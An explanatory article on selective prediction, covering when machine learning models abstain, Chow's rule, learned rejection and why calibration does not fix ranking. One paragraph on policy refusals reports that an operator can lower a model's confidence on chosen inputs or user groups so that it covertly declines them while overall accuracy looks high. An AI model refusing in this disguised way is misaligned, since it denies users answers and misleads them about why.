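# Does a model's refusal to answer mark a hard or risky input? Selective prediction and its assumptions

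## What selective prediction is, and four things an abstention might mean

In selective prediction, a machine learning model may decline to answer some inputs, and people judge it by its accuracy on the inputs it does answer. For example, a program that reads medical scans can pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, and a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. The idea goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 when a pattern-recognition machine should decline. Other names for it include "classification with a reject option" and "learning with abstention".

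An *abstention* occurs when the model declines to answer an input. The model may output a refusal itself, or an outside rule may withhold an answer the model has already produced.

Models are usually allowed to abstain so that they avoid errors. But an abstention can also give information about the input. Someone who sees the model decline may conclude that the question is hard, badly posed, or dangerous to get wrong. Which of these conclusions is sound depends a good deal on what led the model to abstain.

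### The predictor, the score and the threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the standard definition of a *selective predictor* for modern neural networks. A selective predictor pairs an ordinary predictor, which produces an answer for every input, with a rule that decides whether to return that answer or withhold it. The rule usually compares a *confidence score* with a threshold. The system returns the answer if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise.

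Many quantities can serve as the score. An image classifier's last layer typically assigns each class a positive value, with the values summing to one, and the simplest score is the largest of these values. For language models, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores, including the average log-probability of the answer's words and how much ten further answers to the same question agreed in meaning.

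*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate on those inputs, and *selective accuracy* is one minus the selective risk. *Full-coverage accuracy* is the system's accuracy when it has to answer every input.

Coverage and accuracy on the answered questions mean little in isolation. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed.

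The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises in steps. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured it for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At full coverage, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images. Among the images it answered, the error rate was 3.8% at 93% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage.

Selective risk falls along with coverage only if the score is well chosen, a condition stated in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat curve, and if the score tends to be higher on wrong answers, risk rises as coverage shrinks.

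Whether the system abstains also depends on the score, not only on the input and the classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The error rate among the answered images was 10% when the score was the largest class value, and more than 20% when it was based on how much the output varied as they switched off random parts of the network. The classifier and the number of declined images were the same, so the error rates differed only because different images fell below the threshold.

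A score is useful for selective prediction to the extent that it *ranks* the inputs the model gets right above those it gets wrong. *Calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, is a separate property. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and attaches a confidence of 80% to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which questions to decline. Now suppose another model gives 99% to all its correct answers and 98% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values removes every error. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) finds that recalibrating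 a model cannot repair its ranking if the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, because at any given coverage the system still declines the same inputs.

### Four readings of a declined input

A phone app that names plants, lichens and fungi from photographs might return the same message, "unable to identify", for four pictures from one walk.

One picture shows a dandelion gone to seed. Most people could name it, but this app often confuses it with goat's-beard, which has a similar seed head. Another shows a grey lichen that specialists can separate from its relatives only with a chemical test, so nobody could identify the species from the photograph. A third shows a plastic fern outside a café, which has no species. The fourth is a sharp, well-lit picture of an edible field mushroom. The app would name it correctly 97 times in 100, but its designers set a very high threshold for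 anything people might eat, because some deadly mushrooms look much like edible ones.

The message is identical each time. What it would be right to conclude from it is not.

The dandelion is a case of *model-relative difficulty*, the probability that this particular model answers the input wrongly. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) formalizes the idea that difficulty depends on both the item and the model. It scores each item by how much the input helps a given family of models predict the label, compared with models of the same family that never see the input. The higher the score, the easier the item is for that family. A negative score means the model would do better to ignore the input and guess the most common label. A wrong label in the data can cause this, so a model can be marked wrong on an item that isn't hard.

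The lichen has high *intrinsic difficulty*, hardness that doesn't depend on the model. Either the input fails to determine the label, or most solvers miss the item. Intrinsic difficulty usually brings model-relative difficulty with it, since a model can't reliably extract from a photograph what the photograph doesn't contain. The reverse inference, from "this model would fail" to "this is hard", is the tempting one, and several comparisons of people and language models count against it:

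- In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier, so the two kinds of difficulty are related. But of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong, the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5%.
- The mismatch runs the other way in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which used puzzles with constraints on spelling. People found words such as "data" and "papa" easy, and models missed them more than 92% of the time, although the words were plainly in their vocabulary.
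- *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put French trivia questions to models and to five French speakers. On the topics that were hardest for the models, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. (Five people is a small sample, though the contrast is a marked one.)

Asking several models doesn't help much either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate how hard exam items would be for students. The estimates agreed more with one another than with the difficulty students actually experienced. The study tested estimates rather than abstentions, and its models are no longer recent, but it gives some reason to doubt that when models agree an input is hard, people will find it hard too.

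The older literature on the reject option divides abstentions in a different way, which cuts across this one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates *ambiguity rejection*, where the model can't recover the right relation between input and label, from *novelty rejection*, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity rejection covers two situations. In one, the classes inherently overlap, so identical inputs can carry different labels. In the other, the model is too simple for the task, such as a model that draws a straight line where the true boundary is curved. In both, the model makes errors in some region of the input space, and more training data of the same kind doesn't help. Only the second is a defect of the model, but someone who sees only the abstention can't tell which situation caused it.

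The plastic fern example concerns *answerability*, which is whether a question has a correct answer, given its premises and the information supplied. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives two other examples. One is "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", where the novel doesn't exist. The other asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without specifying which film of that name. It would be odd to call these questions hard, because every direct answer to the first is wrong, whoever gives it, and the second becomes easy once someone adds the year 2006.

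Unfamiliar inputs are a related case, because the problem is again a mismatch between the question and what the model has to work with. These inputs do have correct answers, however. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems in which a separate filter measures only how far an input lies from the training data, without using the predictor. Such a filter can reject an input that the predictor would have answered correctly.

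The field mushroom example illustrates *stakes*, the harm that a wrong answer to an input would do. Stakes normally affect the threshold, not the score. Under Chow's rule, for example, the smaller the loss from declining relative to the loss from an error, the higher the confidence a system should require before it answers. A system with a high threshold will decline inputs that it would nearly always get right, so most of those abstentions are not signs of difficulty.

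### Refusals on policy grounds

Suppose the same walker photographs a hallucinogenic mushroom. The app could easily identify it, but declines because the app's maker forbids it to identify illegal drugs. The walker can't infer from this refusal how likely the app was to get the answer wrong.

The language-model literature often counts such cases as abstention too. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It considers whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. In this scheme, the system abstains fully if any one of the three fails completely. This is sensible for designing a chatbot, but it makes the chatbot's abstentions harder to interpret, because three separate causes produce the same output.

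*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides 16 kinds of refusal in a way that is more useful for that purpose. "Cannot" refusals include missing information, an invalid premise and a lack of skill. "Should not" refusals include legal compliance and privacy. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the division isn't clean, because a text-only model asked for a graphic image has both kinds of reason to refuse.

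Policy refusals are easy to confuse with abstentions over high stakes, since both concern harm. But stakes here means the harm a wrong answer could cause, while a policy refusal is often meant to prevent harm from a correct answer. For example, Itai and colleagues include a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and the better the tutorial, the stronger the reason to refuse.

A refusal caused by policy can also look like uncertainty. Rabanser shows that an operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen inputs or groups of users, so that the system abstains on them while its overall accuracy stays high. The wording of a refusal is therefore weak evidence of its cause. Anyone using abstentions as evidence about errors has to exclude policy refusals first, which an outsider may not be able to do.

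### What a rise in accuracy shows

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Its full-coverage accuracy is 80%. Now suppose it can abstain, but its answers are otherwise unchanged. It declines 200 questions and gets 720 of the remaining 800 right. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, while its coverage falls from 100% to 80%.

Of the model's original 800 correct answers, 720 remain after it declines 200 questions. It would therefore have answered 80 of the declined questions correctly and 120 wrongly. *Rejection precision* is the share of declined inputs that the model would have answered wrongly, here 120 out of 200, or 60%.

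For comparison, a system that declined 200 questions at random would discard right and wrong answers in their usual proportions, while a system with a perfect ranking would decline exactly the 200 wrong ones.

| How the 200 questions are chosen | Declined, would have been wrong | Declined, would have been right | Selective accuracy | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (on average) | 40 | 160 | 80% | 20% |
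| By the model in the example | 120 | 80 | 90% | 60% |
| By a perfect ranking | 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Declining questions at random still cuts the number of wrong answers, from 200 to 160. Zhang and colleagues point out that a measure that counts wrong answers over all questions will therefore improve even if the decisions about which questions to decline are no better than chance.

A rejection precision of 60% is realistic. Across nine combinations of model and question set, Zhang and colleagues found averages from 59% to 85%, depending on the confidence score. Such figures need a baseline, because if a model is wrong on 60% of all questions, declining at random would also give a rejection precision of 60%.

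The rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% implies that this model's error rate was higher on the questions it declined than on those it answered. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates on the answered and declined questions: 20% = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%. Since the rate on the answered questions is below the overall rate, the rate on the declined questions must be above it.

That argument depends on the answers staying unchanged. An outside threshold meets this condition because it only withholds answers that already exist, but training a model to abstain can also change its answers. Suppose the model picks its 200 abstentions at random, and training corrects a net 80 of the answers it still gives. Random abstention leaves 160 errors among 800 answers, the corrections reduce that to 80, and accuracy is again 90%, even though the abstentions give no information about which answers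 would have been wrong. Separating the effect of abstaining from the effect of changed answers requires knowing what the model would have answered without the option to abstain, which is why Zhang and colleagues compare each trained model with the model it was trained from.

Even with unchanged answers, the inference applies only to the average over the 200 questions, 80 of which the model would have got right. The totals also don't show how the difficulty is spread. Every declined question might have had a 60% chance of a wrong answer, or 120 might have been hopeless for this model and 80 trivial, with a poor score that failed to separate them. Both cases can produce the same count in one run, so telling them apart would require repeated answers to the same questions. Largely for this reason, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats a question's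 difficulty, measured over repeated runs, as separate from the model's confidence on a given occasion.

None of these figures measures how other solvers would do on the same questions. The 120 questions that the model would have got wrong might be too hard even for specialists, or all as easy as identifying a dandelion.

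## Theory: when declining is the best decision

In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn printing sometimes produced a signal that matched two characters about equally well, and Chow wanted to know which signals a machine should refuse to read. He gave his answer in two papers, from 1957 and 1970, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

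### Chow's rule

Chow assumed that the machine has the true probability of every class, given its measurements. Suppose that a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of d, where d is between 0 and 1.

If the machine answers, its best choice is the most probable class, which has probability p. That answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from answering is also 1 − p. The loss from abstaining is d, whatever the true class is. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected loss when d < 1 − p, or equivalently when p < 1 − d. Losses add up across inputs, and a decision about one input doesn't affect the others, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also minimizes the expected total loss.

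With d = 0.1, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. With d = 0.4, 60% is enough. The class frequencies affect p, but in this derivation the threshold stays at 1 − d. Rabanser writes instead that the threshold also depends on how common each class is.

Chow also proved that a rule of this form gives the lowest error rate for any fixed rate of abstention. This helps a designer who can't say how bad an abstention is compared with an error but knows how many inputs the clerks can handle.

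Under these assumptions, an abstention does mark a raised chance of error: the best available answer is wrong with a probability above d. It also marks intrinsic difficulty, because nobody who sees only the same signal can do better than someone who knows the true probabilities. (A clerk who holds the actual cheque may have more to go on.)

The chance of error on a declined input can still be well below half. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes, each producing readings that follow a bell curve around its own average. The best rule declines every reading within a certain distance of the midpoint between the averages. If the averages are −1 and +1, both standard deviations are 1, and the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, Chow's formula gives a declined band from about −1.1 to +1.1. A machine that answered everything would get 15.9% of readings wrong. With the band, it declines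 52% of readings and has a selective risk of 3.7%, but it would have got only 27% of the declined readings wrong. In any two-class problem, the more probable class is correct at least half the time, so an ideal machine would have been right on at least half of the inputs it declines.

Inputs exactly at the threshold have an error probability of d, so declining slightly more inputs avoids about d errors per extra input declined. At d = 0.1, declining another 1% of all inputs removes errors amounting to about 0.1% of all inputs. As the machine declines more, each extra abstention prevents fewer errors, and Chow remarked that eliminating the last errors generally requires excessive rejection.

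Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from how the share of declined inputs changes with the threshold, without checking any answers. A designer can test the assumed probabilities by comparing the predicted trade-off between errors and abstentions with the one observed on labelled data. A mismatch means that the probabilities are wrong.

### When some errors cost more than others

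Even for cheques, Chow allowed some errors to be worse than others. Reading a four as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a nine. The general version of his rule gives a weight to each combination of true character and decision, works out the expected loss of every decision, including abstention, and picks the decision with the lowest. This may be an answer other than the most probable one. An app that is 97% sure a mushroom is edible might do best to call it poisonous, if a needless warning does less harm than an abstention.

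The penalties for abstaining and for making an error can also vary by input. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (*Learning with Rejection*, 2016) let the penalty for abstaining vary in this way. Chow's comparison still applies, so a model should decline when the probability of error times the penalty for an error on that input exceeds the penalty for abstaining on it.

Take two questions, and let an abstention cost 1 on both:

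- A nurse asks for the safe dose of a common drug. The system is 95% confident, and an error would cost 100. The expected loss from answering is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the system should decline, although the question is easy for it.
- A friend asks which year a half-forgotten film came out. The system is 60% confident, and an error would cost 2. The expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the system should answer, although it will often be wrong.

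Anyone who took these decisions as signs of difficulty would get the order backwards. No single confidence threshold reproduces them either, because a threshold high enough to decline the dose question would decline the film question too. The costs imply a threshold of 99% for the dose and 50% for the film. A single threshold tracks stakes only if the cost of an error, relative to the cost of abstaining, is the same for every input, or if the designer has built the costs into the rule. (Whether language models adjust to stated costs of their own accord is a matter for experiment.)

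The designer has to supply these costs, and Rabanser notes that they depend on domain knowledge and on what users want, so they are easy to get wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes an alternative that needs no abstention cost. The designer sets a maximum selective risk, and the system answers as many inputs as it can without exceeding it.

This changes what an abstention means, because the decision on one input now depends on the others. Suppose the error rate on answered inputs can be at most 5%, and the system gets 1% of easy inputs wrong and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of inputs are easy, it can answer everything, since its overall error rate is 3.9%. If only half are easy, it has to decline 84% of the hard ones. The system may therefore answer a hard input in one clinic and decline the same input in another where fewer inputs are easy, even if the model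 and the stakes are the same.

### Declining for lack of data

Unlike Chow's machine, a program that learns from examples isn't given the probabilities, and abstaining can be justified even when the input is unambiguous.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the simplest case, in which labels contain no noise and the true rule is on the program's list of candidate rules. The program discards every candidate that gets a training example wrong. It answers an input only if all the remaining candidates agree on the answer, and declines otherwise. Since the true rule always remains, the program never makes an error on an input it answers.

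Suppose every fuse of a certain type holds below some fixed current and blows at or above it. The true cutoff is 13 amps, but the program has only four test results. Fuses held at 4 and 9 amps and blew at 15 and 18. Every cutoff above 9 and up to 15 fits these results, so the program answers "holds" up to 9 amps and "blows" from 15 amps upwards, and declines in between.

No input in the declined range is hard. At 10 amps, for example, the fuse always holds, as anyone who had read the rating on its side would know. The program declines at 10 amps because nobody has tested a fuse near that current. If it were forced to answer and guessed that the fuse blows above 12 amps, the middle of the declined range, it would be wrong only between 12 and 13 amps, which is one sixth of that range.

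The range also shrinks as the engineer runs more tests. If the test currents are picked at random between 0 and 20 amps, its width averages about 2 amps after 19 tests and 0.2 amps after 199. An abstention at 10 amps therefore reflects how many tests the engineer has run so far.

No method that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs than one that answers whenever all remaining candidates agree and declines otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this by considering a method that answers an input on which two remaining candidates disagree. One of the two contradicts the answer, and that candidate could be the true rule, so the method can't guarantee zero errors. They also show that for a finite list of candidates, the declined share falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples are enough to guarantee coverage of about 93%, with 95% probability.

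There is no such general guarantee for infinite lists, and in one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples the program declines inputs that are easy to classify. The inputs are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other across a gap, with one class on each arc, and the candidate rules are all the straight lines. A vertical line through the gap sorts every point correctly. But because the arcs curve, some other line can always separate a new point from its neighbours and still fit all the training data. The program therefore declines essentially every new point, however many training examples it has. El-Yaniv and Wiener designed this case to be as bad as possible, and they obtain useful coverage for more ordinary data, such as mixtures of bell curves.

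### What noise changes

Real labels are noisy, and the true rule is often not on the list, so the program cannot guarantee zero errors. A year later, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* required only that, on the inputs it answers, the program do as well as the best rule on its list. The program keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and answers only where all of these rules agree. Under certain conditions on the noise and the rules, the declined region again shrinks as data accumulate.

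However, agreement among good rules no longer implies that the answer is probably right. Suppose the fuses vary, so that the share that blow rises evenly from none at 10 amps to all at 16. The best single cutoff is still 13 amps. After enough tests, every near-best cutoff lies very close to 13, so the program answers "holds" at 12 amps, where a third of the fuses blow. Chow's rule, with a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining, would decline everything between 10.6 and 15.4 amps, and more testing would not narrow that range. Both methods are right by their own standards, but they decline different currents because the program declines where near-best cutoffs disagree, while Chow's rule declines where the chance of error is above 0.1.

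A list that lacks the true rule causes a worse problem. Suppose these fuses also blow in a narrow range around 3 amps. No single cutoff can express this. If few of the tests fall in that range, all the near-best rules still put the cutoff near 13 amps and predict that a fuse holds at 3, so the program gives the wrong answer there every time.

Still, the approach led to a useful confidence score. To score an input, the program retrains while forcing the model to give the opposite answer on that input, and measures how much the training error rises. If the error hardly rises, the data fit either answer about equally well, and the program should decline. El-Yaniv and Wiener compared this with the usual score, the distance from the decision boundary, on six sets of medical data, using simple linear classifiers trained on 100 cases. Their score did better on five sets and made no clear difference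 on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the error rate never fell below 8% with the distance score, however often the program declined, but it fell steadily to zero with their score. These are small datasets and simple models, though.

### Why a threshold can fail when the predictor is imperfect

Chow's rule declines to answer when confidence falls below a threshold, and most selective predictors do the same. But the justification for the threshold assumes the true probabilities are known, and a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a model's confidence runs five points too high for one class only, a designer who wants 90% certainty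 should require 95% for that class and 90% for the others.

Cortes and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model can be the best in a limited family, such as linear classifiers, and still have a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order. It may then be impossible to pick out the right inputs to decline by setting a threshold on that score, even a separate one for each class.

In their counterexample, the inputs lie along a line. The two classes are mixed at the far left, every input in the middle is negative, and every input on the right is positive. The best single cut lies between the middle and the right, and the model's confidence is the distance from that cut. The model should decline the mixed inputs, but they lie far from the cut, so its confidence on them is very high.

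To put numbers on this, let 20% of inputs lie in the mixed stretch, split evenly between the classes, with 40% in the middle and 40% on the right. Answering everything gives an error rate of 10%. Now compare two ways of abstaining:

| What the system declines | Coverage | Selective risk | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10% | – |
| The 40% of inputs nearest the cut (20% on each side) | 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
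| The mixed stretch | 80% | 0% | 50% |

The confidence threshold declines only inputs that the model would have got right, so its selective risk rises. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states the general condition that this example violates. Raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if, and only if, the model's accuracy on inputs between any two thresholds is no higher than its accuracy on inputs above the higher one. Here the model is always right on the inputs near the threshold, but right on only 83% of the rest. Doku calls the condition straightforward and recommends checking it on held-out data before relying on a threshold.

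As a remedy, Cortes and colleagues propose training two functions together, one that predicts and one that decides when to decline, so that the second can decline inputs far from the boundary. They tested this on seven small public datasets against a standard method that uses a confidence threshold. When each declined input counted as a loss of 0.25, their method had a lower average loss on six of the seven datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on five of those. On the skin dataset, its loss was 0.043, against 0.158 for the standard method. When they adjusted the standard method to decline equally often on that dataset, it still got 13.5% of its answers wrong, against 3.0% for their method.

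The liver dataset is the exception. The learned rule declined 98% of its inputs and had a slightly higher loss than the standard method. When a system declines nearly everything, an abstention carries almost no information about the particular input.

Learned rejection took some years to extend to many classes, a history that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) trace in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*. It includes a 2020 proposal by Mozannar and Sontag to treat "abstain" as one more class with its own score. For each example, training raises the score of the correct label with a weight of 1 and the score of "abstain" with a weight of 1 − d. A model flexible enough to fit this objective perfectly abstains exactly when the highest class probability is below 1 − d, which is Chow's rule. So learned rejection and thresholds make the same decisions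 for an ideal predictor and differ only for the imperfect predictors used in practice.

Mao and colleagues added versions that train the predictor first and then the abstention score. These consistently beat the earlier methods that train both at once on three standard image datasets. In all of this work, an abstention no longer has to coincide with low confidence in the predictor's answer, so an outsider can't infer one from the other.

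### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, and Chow's rule handles only ambiguity. It assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so if the signal comes from a coffee stain, the rule still divides 100% of the probability among the numerals.

In the example with two bell curves, the rule can be very confident about a reading that fits neither class. The averages are −1 and +1, so a reading of 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer one, and neither class would realistically produce it. But the reading is so much less likely under the class centered at −1 that the rule puts the chance of error at about one in 500 million. It therefore answers, with more confidence than it has for any normal reading. The rarity of such readings under both classes would reveal the problem, but it cancels out when the machine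 converts its measurements into class probabilities.

Disagreement between candidate rules doesn't reliably detect novelty either. The fuse program answers "blows" for 40 amps, more than twice the highest current in any test, because every remaining cutoff gives that answer. The answer is correct if fuses follow a single cutoff. Without that assumption, the four tests provide no evidence about 40 amps. If the candidates had included rules with a second, higher cutoff, the program would have declined. Whether the program abstains on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on which rules the designer included.

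Rabanser warns that under distribution shift, a confidence threshold can make a model decline too many inputs or answer ones unlike anything in the training data.

Counting how much relevant data the system has is a more direct check, but it also misses some uncertain cases. Doku distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data, as with a new user of a film recommender, from uncertainty due to missing context, as when an established user's tastes have changed. Where data were missing, declining the cases with the fewest past observations improved accuracy almost steadily. But when Doku trained on earlier film ratings and tested on later ones, accuracy fell three times as the threshold rose, no better than when the system abstained at random. A user with hundreds of old ratings has a high count even if those ratings are out of date. Scores based on disagreement between several models, or on how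 recent the data were, reduced the three drops in accuracy to one or two.

More data can help distinguish these causes. If all fuses of a type are identical, further tests soon let the program answer at 10 amps. If they vary, Chow's rule still requires declining at 12 amps after a million tests, and only a better measurement, such as an X-ray of the individual fuse, would change that. For the film recommender, another million ratings from the same past years would raise the counts but leave the errors unchanged.

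## Theory: why real models decline the wrong inputs

Unlike Chow's machine, a trained model has only estimates of the true probabilities, so it can decline the wrong inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a model falls short of perfect selection and traces the shortfall to five sources. Depending on the source, an abstention may indicate a hard input, a weak model or a badly chosen score.

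### The perfect-ranking benchmark

Suppose a model has a full-coverage accuracy of a, and its confidence score puts every right answer above every wrong one. It can then answer a share a of all inputs without an error. Every answer beyond that is wrong. The best possible selective accuracy at coverage c is therefore:

- 1, if c is at most a
- a/c, if c is greater than a

With a = 0.8, the benchmark is 100% at coverages up to 80%, 88.9% at 90% coverage, and 80% at full coverage. The *gap* is this benchmark minus the system's accuracy at the same coverage. The model that answered 800 of 1,000 questions and got 720 right had a selective accuracy of 90%, so its gap was 10 percentage points. Declining 200 questions at random would leave a gap of 20 points.

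The gap also determines how many abstentions were mistaken. When coverage equals the model's accuracy a, the number of wrong answers accepted equals the number of right answers declined. In the example there are 80 of each, so rejection precision is only 60%. In general, rejection precision at this coverage is 1 − gap × a/(1 − a), so the same gap lowers it more for a more accurate model. A model with 95% accuracy and a gap of just 2 points has a rejection precision of 62%, hardly better than the 80%-accurate model with a gap of 10.

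Rabanser and Papernot summarize the gap by averaging it over all coverages. This *gap area* is zero for a perfect ranking. For random abstention it is −a ln a, where a is the model's accuracy. This equals 0.179 when a = 0.8 and never exceeds 0.368. Because the chance level depends on accuracy, a model that makes fewer errors can have a smaller gap area without being any better at finding them.

### Five sources of the gap

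*Label noise* means that the input doesn't determine the label, as with the grey lichen. When a good score leads the app to decline the lichen, the abstention reflects intrinsic difficulty. But noise also makes the benchmark unattainable, because the benchmark ranks inputs by whether the answers were right, while a real score can at best rank them by their chance of being right. If the best answer to every input has the same 80% chance of being right, no score can raise accuracy above 80%. The gap at 80% coverage is then 20 points even with the best possible score, and the declined inputs are exactly as hard as the answered ones.

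*Limited capacity* covers errors that a better model would avoid, such as mistaking a dandelion for goat's-beard. Abstentions on such inputs reflect the model's limits. Rabanser and Papernot have in mind models too simple for the task, but a model can also fall short of the best achievable accuracy because it had too few training examples.

*Ranking error* is the accuracy a system loses by choosing the wrong inputs to answer, with the model's answers held fixed. In Cortes and colleagues' counterexample, the model is most confident on the stretch of inputs with mixed labels. At 60% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy and the confidence threshold gives 83.3%, so all 16.7 points of lost accuracy are ranking error. *Know When to Abstain* uses a classical result in statistics to show that the ideal order ranks inputs by how much more likely they are to occur among the model's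 right answers than among its wrong ones.

*Finite samples* affect where the threshold falls. If a designer aims for 80% coverage and sets the threshold on 100 validation inputs, the actual coverage will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 inputs. Whether the system declines a borderline input then depends partly on which inputs were in the validation sample. This too is a selection mistake, though usually a small one. Small samples also make the measured gap less precise. By the inequality that Rabanser and Papernot use, an accuracy measured on 100 answers can be off by 14 points at 95% confidence.

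The last source combines *optimization error* and *distribution shift*. Training may not find the best model the network could represent, and the resulting abstentions reflect the limits of one training run. Abstentions caused by shift are harder to classify. If the plant app learned from summer photographs and someone uses it in January, its answers get worse and its ranking may too. Some abstentions will then reflect a real weakness on bare twigs, and others will be selection mistakes.

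We usually cannot attribute a single abstention to one of these sources. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources interact, since a larger network often improves both the answers and their ranking.

The benchmark also counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they could do. An app that declines to identify an edible mushroom at 97% confidence but identifies a dandelion at 60% may be weighing errors exactly as its designers intended, yet by this benchmark it ranks the two inputs wrongly.

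### A flaw in the printed bound

Rabanser and Papernot state a theorem that, at any coverage, the gap is at most the sum of a noise term, a capacity term and a ranking term. For a gap measured in practice, finite samples, optimization and shift add further terms to the bound. The noise term is the average chance, among answered inputs, that even the most probable label is wrong. For a problem with classes 0 and 1, they define the capacity term as the average absolute difference between the chance that the model is right and the chance that the label is 1.

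This definition doesn't measure capacity. Whenever the model predicts class 1, the two probabilities are the same, so the term is zero however bad the prediction is. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.1 for every input and the model always predicts class 1:

- The model is right 10% of the time, so a = 0.1.
- The noise term is 0.1, because the best possible prediction, class 0, is wrong 10% of the time.
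- The capacity term is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.
- The ranking term is 0, because all inputs are equally likely to be answered correctly.

The theorem then implies that the gap is at most 0.1. But at 10% coverage the benchmark is 1 and the model's accuracy is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. The longer proof in the paper's appendix repeats the same definition, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

Defining the capacity term as the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy on the answered inputs fixes the problem. In the example, this term is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the bound becomes 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which matches the gap.

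The repaired bound is true, but it can count errors caused by poor ranking twice, because the noise and capacity terms now add up to the entire error rate on answered inputs. In the example with the mixed stretch, the noise and ranking terms are each 16.7 points, so the bound is twice the actual gap. Measuring noise and capacity on the inputs that an ideal ranking would answer avoids the double counting. The three terms then add up to exactly the gap for any coverage up to a. In the example, noise and capacity become zero, and ranking accounts for the whole gap.

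None of this affects the experiments, which change one condition at a time and measure the total gap.

### Why calibration is not enough

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated confidence to fit its observed accuracy, but it can't repair the ranking if the scores keep their order. Here are four made-up inputs, three of which the model gets right:

| Input | Model's answer | Original score | Rescaled score | Re-ranked score |
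|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | Wrong | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C | Right | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | Right | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The original scores average 95%, although the model is right only 75% of the time. Rescaling lowers the average to 75%, but a system that must decline one input still declines D, which the model gets right, and answers B, which it gets wrong. Its selective accuracy is two out of three with either set of scores. The re-ranked scores also average 75%, but with them the system declines B and makes no errors.

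Calibration does matter when the threshold is a fixed level of confidence, as under Chow's rule. With a threshold of 0.85, the system answers all four inputs under the original scores but only A under the rescaled ones. So recalibration can correct how often a system declines without changing which inputs it declines first.

Some recalibration methods change the order slightly. *Temperature scaling*, the most common one, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This always preserves the order of the confidence scores when there are two classes, but may not when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At a temperature of 3,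 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Raising the temperature most increases the relative weight of classes that score well below the top one, and the first input has two such classes while the second has one.

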